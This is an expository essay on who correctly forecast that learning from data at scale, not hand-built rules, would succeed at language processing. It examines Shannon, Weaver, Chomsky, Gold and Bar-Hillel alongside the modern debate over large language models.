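# Who correctly predicted that scale rather than hand-built rules would crack language

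## What was forecast and what counts as being right

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that read, translate and write human language. IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a translation program in 1954, two years before the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. For the next sixty years, linguists, programmers, statisticians and futurists disagreed about how machines would come to handle language, and many of them published their predictions. One camp expected people to write the knowledge of a language into programs as grammars and dictionaries, while the other expected programs to learn it from examples. The second camp turned out to be right, though the systems that proved it were vastly larger than the ones its early members built.

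### Two ways to correct a sentence

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives the example *Their are two midterms*, where the writer meant *There*. Either camp could build a program that catches the mistake.

The first camp would use hand-built rules, meaning grammar, dictionaries, facts or inference steps that people write into a program. To catch the mistake in *their are*, a programmer might write a rule that *their* is possessive and so needs a noun after it, with no verb in between. The program looks up *are* in its dictionary, finds a verb and suggests *there*. The work is in making the rules and the dictionary complete. A thorough dictionary will also list *are* as a noun, a metric unit of a hundred square metres, and the rule will then miss the mistake until the programmer adds another rule for land measurement.

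A program that learns from examples counts word pairs in a large body of text, finds that *there are* is far more common than *their are*, and suggests the more common pair. It contains no rule about possession, and nobody has to consider that *are* is also a unit of land area. But the program relies only on its counts, so if the text were full of the same mistake, the program would learn it too.

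Written rules can also be less accurate than they look. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig checked the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone gives the right order about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers the figure to about 75%, because words with CIE, such as *science*, *ancient* and *species*, outnumber words with CEI by almost three to one. A bigger table of letter counts would predict spelling far more accurately, but Norvig concedes that it offers no concise insight into how spelling works.

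### Language models, perplexity and scale

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next word. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any stretch of text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, the model's input is *So long and thanks for*. The model gives *all* a probability of 0.44 and *the* 0.33, which leaves less than a quarter for all other words combined. The model can also write, by picking a word according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

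The simplest kind of language model is the n-gram model, which predicts a word from only the previous word or few words, using counts from a body of text. Jurafsky and Martin build one from 9,332 questions that people put to a computerised restaurant guide in Berkeley. The word *I* occurs 2,533 times and *want* follows it 827 times, so the probability of *want* after *I* is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. Most possible pairs never occur in the text, including perfectly good ones, so builders of these models shift a little probability from the pairs they have counted to the pairs they have not. Even a long text contains few of the possible pairs. Shakespeare's works use 29,066 distinct words, which make about 844 million possible pairs, but the works run to fewer than 900,000 words in total.

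Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 as it reached each one. A word's surprisal in bits is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach its probability, so the four words have surprisals of 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. The perplexity is 2 raised to that average, or 4. This means the model did as badly as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. The textbook definition gives the same answer, since the probability of the whole text is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

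Perplexity is much higher for real text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962. Using one preceding word reduced it to 170, and using two reduced it to 109. Despite that large improvement, a model of the same newspaper that used two preceding words still produced incoherent text, such as a sentence that begins "They also point to ninety nine point six billion dollars from two hundred". Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and a lower one usually, but not always, means better performance on a practical task such as translation. So anyone who predicted that falling perplexity would lead all the way to conversation could have been wrong.

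A neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, can do the same job as a table of counts. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts, such as *hard* and *difficult*, get similar lists. What the network learns about one then carries over to the other, whereas a table of counts treats them as unrelated.

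Scale means the amount of training text, computation and adjustable numbers (parameters) in a learning system. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first neural language model, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2000, learned from 32 million tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give a rule of thumb that parameters and text should each grow roughly as the square root of the available computation, so a hundred times the computation calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

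More text alone was not enough to crack language. In the lecture slides *History of Natural Language Processing*, the Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning lists a 2007 n-gram model built on 2 trillion tokens, about 600 times as much text as was used to train the neural models that changed the field in 2018. He argues that the n-gram model was not flexible enough to benefit from the extra text. Researchers still dispute how much of the eventual result scale explains.

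### How it turned out

Hand-built systems dominated research from about 1965 until the early 1990s. Manning's slides show how such a system would interpret *The red apple is on the table*. The program splits the sentence into words and uses a grammar to arrange them in a tree. A dictionary supplies a small logical formula for each word, and further rules combine these formulas up the tree into a single one, which states that a certain red apple is on a certain table. Some of these programs were used commercially to query databases. Developers had to write in beforehand the words and constructions each program needed.

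Statistical methods entered the field from speech recognition, where a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek developed n-gram models between 1975 and 1985. Researchers who worked on text switched quickly once the change began. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) cites an analysis of about 16,500 papers that dates the start to 1988. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021), Church and Liberman recall that very few papers at the field's main conferences were statistical in 1990, and that nearly all were a decade later. Norvig, who had spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work, also switched, and saw nobody switch the other way.

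Those statistical systems learned only in a limited way, however. Researchers in the early 1990s had text collections in the low tens of millions of words, and as Manning recounts in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), their first attempts to learn the structure of language from raw text mostly failed. The field turned to text that people had labelled by hand, marking the grammar of sentences, the senses of words and the names of companies, and programs learned to reproduce the labels. People still supplied a good deal of linguistic knowledge, but as labelled examples instead of rules.

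From about 2013 neural networks took over, at first doing the same labelled tasks somewhat better. Manning dates the bigger change to 2018, when researchers trained very large networks on billions of words of unlabelled text, only to predict missing or upcoming words. Nearly any knowledge helps with this. To continue *The square root of 4 is*, a model needs arithmetic, and to continue *The author of "A Room of One's Own" is*, it needs literary history. In 2019 researchers found that a model could answer a typed question by continuing the text, without task-specific training.

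Learning to predict text was not enough to make a model a helpful assistant. When a user asked one of OpenAI's early GPT models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further. They fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, then have people or another model choose the better of two responses and adjust it towards the kind they prefer. More recently, they have also trained it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

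By August 2026 Jurafsky and Martin had written that these models sometimes translate as well as professional translators or better, and that they have "completely revolutionized" programming. Models converse, answer questions and help people write in a second language, and some act as agents, calling other programs to carry out a task. In conversation, they rarely ask what an ambiguous request means, and they tend to be overconfident. The sentence trees of the older systems are now used mainly in research. Researchers who look inside the networks find that learning to predict words has produced something like those trees, though nobody programmed them in.

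### Four claims a forecaster could be right about

The same person can predict that machines will learn language from data and that they will converse by 2001, and be right about only one. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions into types before judging them. Four claims about language need separate verdicts.

The learning claim is the forecast that programs learning from examples would beat programs with hand-built rules. This had come true in research on text by about 2000.

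The scale claim is the stronger forecast that general learning methods would reach broad language ability mainly through more data and computation. Many people could accept the learning claim but reject this one, for instance because they expected progress to come from better labels or from statistical models that used more linguistics.

The date claim is a forecast of when machines would reach a stated level of language ability. It should be judged separately, partly because people are so bad at predicting dates that dismissing everyone who got one wrong would leave hardly anyone to learn from. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts among the forecasters contradicted one another.

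The mechanism claim is the forecast that the working system would be a large neural network trained to predict text. It is the most specific of the four claims, and it was not obvious even when the parts were available. Language models existed under that name from 1975, but Manning points out that researchers did not regard them as a path to artificial intelligence. They thought that would require models of memory, stores of knowledge, planning systems and abstract reasoning.

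Anyone who made the scale claim or the mechanism claim also accepted learning from examples, but a person could make the learning claim without making the other two. Being right about learning alone is therefore the easiest way to be right, and the least informative about a forecaster's judgement.

A hypothetical engineer writes in 1989: "By 2005 computers will converse on any subject, using tables of word counts instead of grammars. Fifty million words of carefully labelled text will be enough, and more will add little."

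| Claim | The engineer's forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Counts will beat grammars | Statistical programs displaced hand-built ones during the 1990s | Right |
| Scale | Fifty million labelled words will do | Developers used trillions of words, nearly all unlabelled | Wrong |
| Date | Open conversation by 2005 | Open conversation in the early 2020s | Wrong by more than 15 years |
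| Mechanism | Tables of word counts | Large neural networks trained to predict text | Wrong |

Checking only a single row, a colleague looking back in 2000 would have called this engineer a visionary, while one looking back in 2005, when there was still no talking computer, would have called the same forecast a failure.

### What counts as a forecast, and as success

"Cracking" language here means translating, summarising, answering questions and conversing well on subjects that the builders did not prepare for. The Météo system, which was translating Canadian weather reports between English and French in the 1970s, does not meet this standard, because it relied on weather reports using few words in few arrangements. Some philosophers and linguists deny that even open-ended performance amounts to understanding, but performance is a fairer measure for old forecasts because people on both sides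 of the argument can observe it.

There is no single date on which machines cracked language. Researchers were prompting models with plain questions in 2019, GPT-3 was doing tasks from a description or a few examples in 2020, and Manning's slides date the era of large language models from 2022. A forecast that gave a date should therefore be judged by when models reached the level of ability it named. Most of the older forecasts missed by decades, so the choice between 2019 and 2022 makes no difference to them.

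A forecast counts if it appears in a dated text from before 2015 and the outcome could have contradicted it. This rule excludes remarks such as "computers will one day understand us", which no event could refute, and recollections in which someone explains decades later what they had always believed.

The dividing line is 2015 because of how the field changed that year. Manning, in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), names it as the year when deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, hit the main language conferences with full force. Anyone who favoured neural networks after that was partly reporting what everyone could see, whereas the question had been open before. Even in late 2015, Manning observed that neural networks had cut errors far less in higher-level language tasks than in speech and image recognition, and thought it could easily stay that way.

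Two statements from late 2014, both quoted by Manning, are just early enough to count. In September the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan was "much less convinced" for language than for vision that the way forward was to combine huge amounts of data with black-box learning. This doubt bears directly on the scale claim, but it isn't a flat prediction, so the outcome counts against Jordan's leaning more than against his exact words. In November Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said he would be disappointed if within five years no system could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened in it. This was a hope, but it set a deadline and a test that anyone could have run in November 2019. At the opening of a Facebook laboratory in June 2015, Yann LeCun, another founder, called natural language understanding the next big step for deep learning. He was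 right, but his remark came about six months too late to count.

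## Forecasts from mathematics and linguistic theory

Some of the earliest views about machines and language came from people who had no program to test. They reasoned from the structure of language, or from what any learner could infer from a sample of it. Their arguments are more exact than most forecasts, and a few are proofs, so readers can usually find the premise that failed.

### Shannon's guessing game

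In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", in which he treated English as the output of a random process and imitated it with n-gram models. This raised the question of how predictable English could be. Even the best possible predictor, using all the preceding text, could not predict every letter with certainty. Shannon called its average surprisal per letter the entropy of the language.

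In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used letter counts to approximate the uncertainty of English text. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits of uncertainty. Allowing for how common each letter is reduces this to 4.14 bits, knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, but he had estimated, partly by extrapolation, that statistics over eight letters would give about 2.3 bits. Counting eight-letter strings directly was impractical in 1951 because there are about 209 billion possible strings.

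Shannon used a person as the predictor, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". The person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and after each wrong guess Shannon supplied the right letter. In one passage the person got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right, or 69%, with most of the mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version the person kept guessing until the right letter came up. The first guess was right for 79 of 102 characters, and only eight took more than five guesses.

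To turn guesses into bits, Shannon imagined that the guesser had an identical twin. Given only the number of guesses each letter took (1, 1, 5, 1, 2 and so on), the twin could make the same guesses in the same order and rebuild the passage. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text. Most of them are 1s, so the text contains little information.

The guessing scores fix the entropy only within a range. Suppose a guesser finds the right letter on the first guess half the time, on the second a quarter of the time, and on the third and fourth an eighth of the time each. If the guesser was equally unsure at every letter, the entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. But the same scores could come from someone who was certain a quarter of the time, undecided between two equally likely letters another quarter, and undecided among four equally likely letters the remaining half, which averages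 1.25 bits.

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no preceding letters, the best possible first guess is right about 18% of the time. With 100 preceding letters, the person guessing was right on the first try in 80 of the 100 samples. From the results, Shannon estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss. Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error, but the estimate has held up. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later put the value at 1.1 bits or less.

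Shannon made no forecast about machines in this work, though his results would have supported one. Extending the context from eight letters to a hundred removed about half of the remaining uncertainty, and no table of counts could cover strings of a hundred letters. A reader in 1951 could have concluded that good prediction needs long contexts and something other than a table. Mahoney added the step Shannon left out, arguing that building a machine that could predict text as well as a person would solve artificial intelligence. Together, their ideas come close to the mechanism claim, but neither specifies a neural network.

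### Weaver's Russian code

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, made a forecast. During the war a colleague had told him about a man who deciphered a Turkish message of about 100 words without knowing Turkish or what language the message was in. Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and that languages must therefore have statistical regularities in common. In March 1947 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, that one could treat an article in Russian as "really written in English" but put into code.

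Wiener was not persuaded, because he thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague and their connotations too extensive. He considered mechanising language "very premature", and it remained so for at least forty years. Weaver replied that entering every two-word combination from a 2,000-word vocabulary as if it were a single word would take four million entries, which he did not think formidable for a modern computer.

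Weaver (1949) described four lines of attack in *Translation*, a memorandum he circulated in the hope of stimulating someone better qualified. One was to use context. A reader who sees only the word *fast* cannot tell whether it means rapid or motionless, but can tell after seeing enough words on either side. Weaver proposed measuring how many words that takes. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel later attacked this idea. Weaver already knew that a dictionary of whole phrases was infeasible, because five-word phrases from the 2,000-word vocabulary he considered would need 3.2 × 10^16 entries.

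Weaver based another argument on a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, that a machine of a certain kind can draw any legitimate conclusion from a finite set of premises. He reasoned that translation must be formally solvable to the extent that written language is logical. He then proposed treating translation as code-breaking and remarked that the problem is basically statistical. He thought translation with a stated percentage of error was almost surely attainable, though "perfect" translation almost surely was not. He had no hope for literary translation, where style and idiom matter most.

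Weaver thought the most promising approach was a fourth one, in which a program would translate from Chinese into some universal base and then from that into Arabic. He compared speakers of different languages to people shouting to each other from tall towers, who would do better to go down to the basement that all the towers share. He expected the approach to need a tremendous amount of work on the logical structure of languages before anyone could build anything.

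Weaver was right, long before most of the field, that translation is a statistical problem and that a tolerable error rate was the proper goal (a reviewer in 1988 still regarded the idea as refuted). But he expected scholars to find the common basement by analysis, and he proposed statistical studies as a preliminary step, which falls somewhat short of the learning claim. Something like the basement does seem to exist. Researchers find representations in today's language models that carry over from one language to another. The models acquired these in training, without the logical groundwork Weaver had thought necessary.

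### Colorless green ideas

The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized models like Shannon's. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he described a grammar of English as a device that produces all the grammatical sentences of the language and no ungrammatical ones. His best-known argument that statistics cannot supply such a device has four steps.

1. English speakers recognise that *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* is grammatical and that the same words in reverse, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*, are not. They read the first aloud with normal sentence intonation and remember it more easily. Meaning cannot explain the difference, since both are nonsense.
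2. Presumably neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English before.
3. A statistical model judges strings by how often they or their parts have occurred, so it must rule out both as equally remote from English.
4. Therefore knowing what is grammatical is not a matter of knowing frequencies.

He made the same point with the phrase *I saw a fragile*. A speaker may never have heard *whale* or *of* follow it, but knows at once that only *whale* is grammatical there.

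The second step is false if "any part" includes pairs of words. In *The counterrevolutionary*, a hostile account of Chomsky's early work, Kornai found *colorless green* in an 1887 mining journal, ideas that sleep in an 1868 book, and *we would sleep furiously* in a 1932 volume. This is a minor problem for Chomsky's argument, since such pairs are still very rare and he could have chosen others.

The more serious mistake is in the third step, which is true only of a model that gives zero probability to everything it has not seen. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, identified this unstated assumption and noted that a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good for giving unseen events some probability was published in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

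Pereira then ran the test with a model in which each word leads, with certain probabilities, to one of 16 hidden classes, and each class leads to the next word. The program learned the classes from newspaper text by adjusting the probabilities until they fitted the text well. Such a model can give a sensible probability to a word pair absent from its training text, because similar words appear there in the same order. As Kornai observes, adjective before noun, noun before verb and verb before adverb are all common. Pereira's model made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model that had no classes, using books from 1800 to 1954 so that the text could not include Chomsky's sentence, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

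The comparison works because the two strings contain the same words. In general, a long grammatical sentence full of rare words can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Lau, Clark and Lappin explored in 2017 whether a theory of grammar could still be based on probabilities, and Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues replied to them in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*. So meeting this particular challenge did not show that Pereira's model knew English grammar, and with 16 classes and a memory of one word, it certainly did not.

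In 2000, Pereira credited the recent successes of statistical methods to exponential growth in computer speed and storage, but held that the extra power would have been irrelevant if the models could not generalise to new data. This was a better account of what would matter than either "more data" or "better theory" alone.

Zellig Harris, whom Chomsky thanks in his preface for frequent discussions, had already taken a less polarised position. He held that each word has a roughly stable likelihood of occurring with given other words, and that learners could use these regularities to find the words and structures of a language. Pereira points out that Harris never proposed how learners would do this, and believes the omission gave Chomsky an opening.

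### If, then, either, or

Chomsky also gave a sound proof, in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), about the limits of finite-state machines. These machines have a fixed number of internal states and move from one to another as they produce each word. An n-gram model is one of them, with the last few words as its state. English has pairs of words that depend on each other at a distance, such as *if* and *then* or *either* and *or*. A whole *either … or* sentence can stand between *if* and *then*, another *if … then* sentence can stand inside that, and so on. Chomsky showed that a sentence with m such dependencies needs a machine with at least 2^m states. If there is no limit to the nesting, no finite number of states is enough.

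Norvig gives an example that is easier to follow. In *She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment*, the verb must agree with *she*, however many times the speaker says *ever*. An n-gram model uses only a fixed number of preceding words, so enough repetitions put *she* out of its range. Norvig accepts this criticism of n-gram models, but not of statistical models in general. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, is a statistical model that can keep track of nested phrases. It has rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase" and assigns a probability to each.

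The proof also works as an engineering forecast only if there is no limit on how deeply dependencies can nest. Ten nested dependencies would need 1,024 states, which a computer can handle easily, and few people ever nest that many. Chomsky considered this reply in 1956 and wrote that, with a limit, a finite-state grammar would not be literally impossible but would be so complex as to be of little use or interest. He meant of little interest to a linguist who wants to understand English, so the objection may not matter to an engineer who wants a working translator.

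Chomsky also drew a narrower conclusion, that n-gram models do not get closer to a grammar of English as n increases. They exclude more and more grammatical sentences as improbable and still allow vast numbers of ungrammatical strings. This held up well as a prediction about n-gram models, though his readers went wrong by concluding more than this. The n-gram model built on two trillion tokens in 2007 did not lead to a system that could converse.

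Instead, many drew a broader conclusion, and Chomsky encouraged them. In 1969 he called the "probability of a sentence" an entirely useless notion. He argued that, on empirical grounds, the probability of his producing a given English sentence is indistinguishable from the probability of his producing a given Japanese one, since both are practically zero. Quine (1970) quotes and disputes this passage in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*.

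The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that Chomsky had left out the circumstances. Solubility would be a useless notion too if it meant the chance that a lump of sugar dissolves, whether or not anyone has put it in water. Quine was defending his own view of language as a set of dispositions and had no interest in machines, but his correction fits language models, where the circumstances are the preceding words. In an example of Kornai's, a simple model gives *to* a probability of 0.35 after *There are many trivial ways* and only 0.006 after *Hey have you heard that*. Multiplying such probabilities over a whole sentence gives a tiny number, but Pereira found that one sentence's tiny probability can be 200,000 times another's.

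### A billion numbers in a childhood

In 1963 George Miller and Chomsky used a calculation to argue against statistical learning. A model of English based on word sequences would have about 10^9 parameters, they said, and nobody could seriously propose that a child learns the values of all of them in a childhood of 10^8 seconds.

To learn a billion parameters in a hundred million seconds, a child would have to learn ten per second, day and night. A hundred million seconds is a little over three years, which is short for a childhood, but even over eighteen years, or about 570 million seconds, the child would have to learn nearly two per second.

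The unstated premise is that each parameter must be learned separately. Norvig replied that nobody proposes to learn them one by one. A learner can set many near-zero values at once and adjust the important ones as evidence comes in. Pereira's classes reduce the number of parameters. For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a table of all pairs has 400 million entries, whereas 16 classes need only about 640,000 numbers, and one observed pair then affects the estimates for thousands of others. A neural network can even adjust all its connections in each training step. Norvig also doubted that a billion was an absurd number of things to know. An adult speaker of English knows that an important football match is *the big game*, never *the large game*, and knows a huge number of similar facts.

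Miller and Chomsky's argument is stronger as a claim about children. Llama 3.1 learned from 15 trillion tokens, which a child would need about 475,000 years to hear at one token per second. Machines learned language from more text than any person could encounter, so their success does not explain how a child learns it from so little. Miller and Chomsky were right to think time and evidence were scarce for a child, but wrong to treat this as a limit on statistical learning in general, because a machine can train on far more text than a child hears in eighteen years.

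### Learning from correct sentences alone

E. M. Gold's theorem of 1967 seemed the strongest result of all because it put limits on every possible learner. Gold imagined a learner who hears only sentences that belong to the language and is never told that a sentence is wrong. Every sentence of the language eventually appears, but in any order, however misleading. After each sentence, the learner names a grammar. To succeed, the learner must eventually settle on a correct grammar and keep it, for every language in the class considered and every order of presentation.

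Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class from grammatical sentences alone if the class contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages that context-free grammars can generate form such a class.

A small example shows the same problem. Suppose one language allows at most one *very* before *good*, another at most two, another at most three, and so on, and one more language has no limit. A learner who has heard up to three can guess "at most three". If the truth is "no limit", a devious speaker can wait for that guess and then use four, wait for the next guess and then use five, and keep the learner changing grammars forever. If the learner guesses "no limit" but the true limit is three, every later sentence will fit the guess, so the learner will never discover the mistake.

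Chomsky and others took Gold's theorem to mean that children must be born with a language organ that rules out most grammars. Norvig, following the philosopher Kent Johnson, objects that Gold's task has almost nothing in common with a child's, because parents do not choose their sentences to mislead and no child has to arrive at a perfect grammar.

In 1969 J. J. Horning got the opposite result under different conditions. He assumed that a probabilistic context-free grammar generates the sentences at random, and that the learner only has to come within an arbitrarily small error. Probabilities help because the absence of a sentence becomes evidence that the language doesn't allow it. Suppose that in the language with no limit, one sentence in a thousand has more than three *very*s. The chance of hearing 10,000 sentences without one of these is about 1 in 22,000, so a learner who has heard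 none can safely guess that the limit is three. If speakers do go beyond three, but only once in a billion sentences, the learner will guess wrong, but the error will hardly matter.

Horning's result got around Gold's impossibility proof, but nobody could have built a program on it. Pereira points out that it did not establish how large a sample a learner needs, and that finding a good grammar can take an impractical amount of computing even when the sample contains enough information. People interested in how children learn language seem to have ignored Horning's result. The mathematics left the question open in 1969, and anyone who thought Gold had settled it was relying on conditions that neither children nor machines have to meet.

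### Explanation and engineering

Chomsky was mostly asking what a speaker of English knows, not forecasting, so most of this makes him look like a worse forecaster than he was. In *Syntactic Structures* he rejects probabilistic models of grammar, but he concedes in a footnote on the same page that such models of language *use* "can be quite rewarding". He adds that a closer link between statistics and syntax is not unthinkable, but that every suggestion he knows of has obvious flaws. Kornai accuses him of a "disinformation campaign" against information theory, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. Kornai is more convincing about the effect, which was that generations of linguists grew up believing that probability had no place in their subject.

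At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky said that statistical work on language had some successes and a lot of failures. He said it measured success in a way that was new to science, as "approximating unanalyzed data".

Norvig's essay replied to this, and one of its examples illustrates Chomsky's view. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other, which makes n(n − 1)/2 handshakes for n justices. A table of the answers for zero to nine justices (0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36) gives the same predictions, but only the formula helps if Congress adds a tenth. Chomsky wanted the formula for language and thought statisticians were compiling the table. Norvig granted that nobody can understand a model by reading its billions of parameters, but argued that one can learn from where it succeeds and fails. He also thought language was too messy for a neat formula.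 Dictionaries list *quake* as a verb that takes no object, yet someone has written *It quaked her bowels*, which is hard to classify in a theory that sorts sentences only into grammatical and ungrammatical.

Norvig also said in 2011 that the field needed a probabilistic model covering "words, syntax, semantics, context, discourse, etc." This was a good description of what large language models would later do. He was right about learning from data, but he did not say that the model would be a neural network trained to predict text, and the models he discussed most were probabilistic grammars.

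### Where linguists stand now

In 2023 Steven Piantadosi published "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". Linguists answered with "Modern Language Models Refute Nothing" and "Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century" (2023). Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald tried to find a middle position in their 2025 article "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models", which drew 25 commentaries, some of them furious.

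Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that many of the objections still rest on Chomsky's 1957 argument. The critics object that language has hierarchical structure, while language models learn from strings of words, and that Chomsky showed the statistics of strings are not enough. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn from sounds and end up knowing more than sounds. They compare citing the failures of n-gram models against today's systems to citing the Wright brothers' early flights as evidence that jets cannot cross the Atlantic.

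To turn *The dog that can bark will run* into a question, an English speaker moves *will*, the auxiliary of the main clause, and leaves *can* in place, even though *can* comes first. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained neural networks to form questions and found that the networks had learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues showed that networks trained on the same data with a different, more realistic objective learned the hierarchical rule that English speakers use, so the earlier failure depended on the training objective.

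Some linguists remain unconvinced. Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics". Murphy and colleagues argue that the models miss fundamental principles of linguistic structure. They cite a study that asked models, among other things, whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical if *glart* can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure of the answer themselves. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave the intended answer and added a sensible caveat about which alien was pleasing which.

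In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) objects to using such questions as a test at all, since children speak long before they can judge grammar explicitly. Models that have only learned to predict text also seem unable to make those judgements, but researchers can recover grammaticality from the surprisal the models assign to sentences. In 1957 Chomsky said that something very close to this could not be done.

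Another objection is that language models learn impossible languages, meaning ones no human community could have, as easily as English, and so reveal little about people. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained models on distorted versions of English and found every one harder to learn than English itself. Hunter replied in 2025 that they had not compared impossible languages with ones built from phrases, as human languages are. Requiring models to find impossible languages harder may be too strict anyway, because in a 2003 experiment people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian.

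Philip Resnik's objection is more cautious and harder to answer. If aliens learned to write English by reading everything ever published, he asks, why would anyone expect their brains to work like ours? Futrell and Mahowald concede that the mechanisms may differ, but would study the aliens anyway. They agree with the sceptics that language models do not replace linguistic theory, and still consider that theory the best account of what speakers know.

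Futrell and Mahowald argue that a researcher of the 1980s who worked on neural networks, or who thought that words get their meanings from the words around them, could look at today's models and say "see, I knew it could work!" A follower of Chomsky would find that harder to say, because the models were not developed from Chomsky's kind of grammar. If the networks turned out to have learned on their own the structures his tradition describes, Futrell and Mahowald would call that a striking victory for it. They mention some intriguing evidence that this has happened, but treat the question as open.

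## Forecasts from sentences thought too hard for machines

While Chomsky and Gold argued about whole languages, other forecasters argued from a single sentence that any reader understands. They worked out what the reader must know to understand it and asked how a machine could ever know the same thing. These forecasts are easier to check than a theorem because someone can eventually give the sentence to a machine.

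### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) made up a very short story in which a boy called Little John looks for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. The story includes the sentence *The box was in the pen*. Bar-Hillel assumed that *pen* could mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every reader picks the playpen without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to pick the right meaning.

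Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and the story doesn't include this fact. Bar-Hillel used the example to answer Weaver, who had thought that enough surrounding words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel agreed that they would for an intelligent reader, but argued that a machine could take in the whole book and still not know the sizes.

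His colleagues usually replied by asking why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and in 1960 nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

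Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and admitted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a person would have to check the machine's work. He also warned against judging progress by the number of ambiguities a program removes. A twenty-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible translations. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts this to 81, which makes the job look nearly finished. He expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent, and a few percent to remain out of reach forever.

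In 1960 Bar-Hillel ruled out fully automatic, high-quality translation only for "the foreseeable future", and he was right for about half a century. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, claiming that machine translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". This is now false, if Jurafsky and Martin are right that language models sometimes match professionals. It was a respectable opinion at the time. Oettinger (1963) agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique, and John Pierce of Bell Laboratories later made a similar argument about speech recognition.

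Bar-Hillel's premise that translators need knowledge of the world has held up well, but he was wrong to assume that somebody would have to supply that knowledge to the machine. The Cyc project later tried to write the encyclopedia by hand. Language models instead learn this knowledge from text that people wrote for other reasons. People write about putting toys in playpens and pens in pockets, and a network predicts their words better if it captures something about which things fit inside which. Like a person, it doesn't need a separate entry for every fact about eight chairs.

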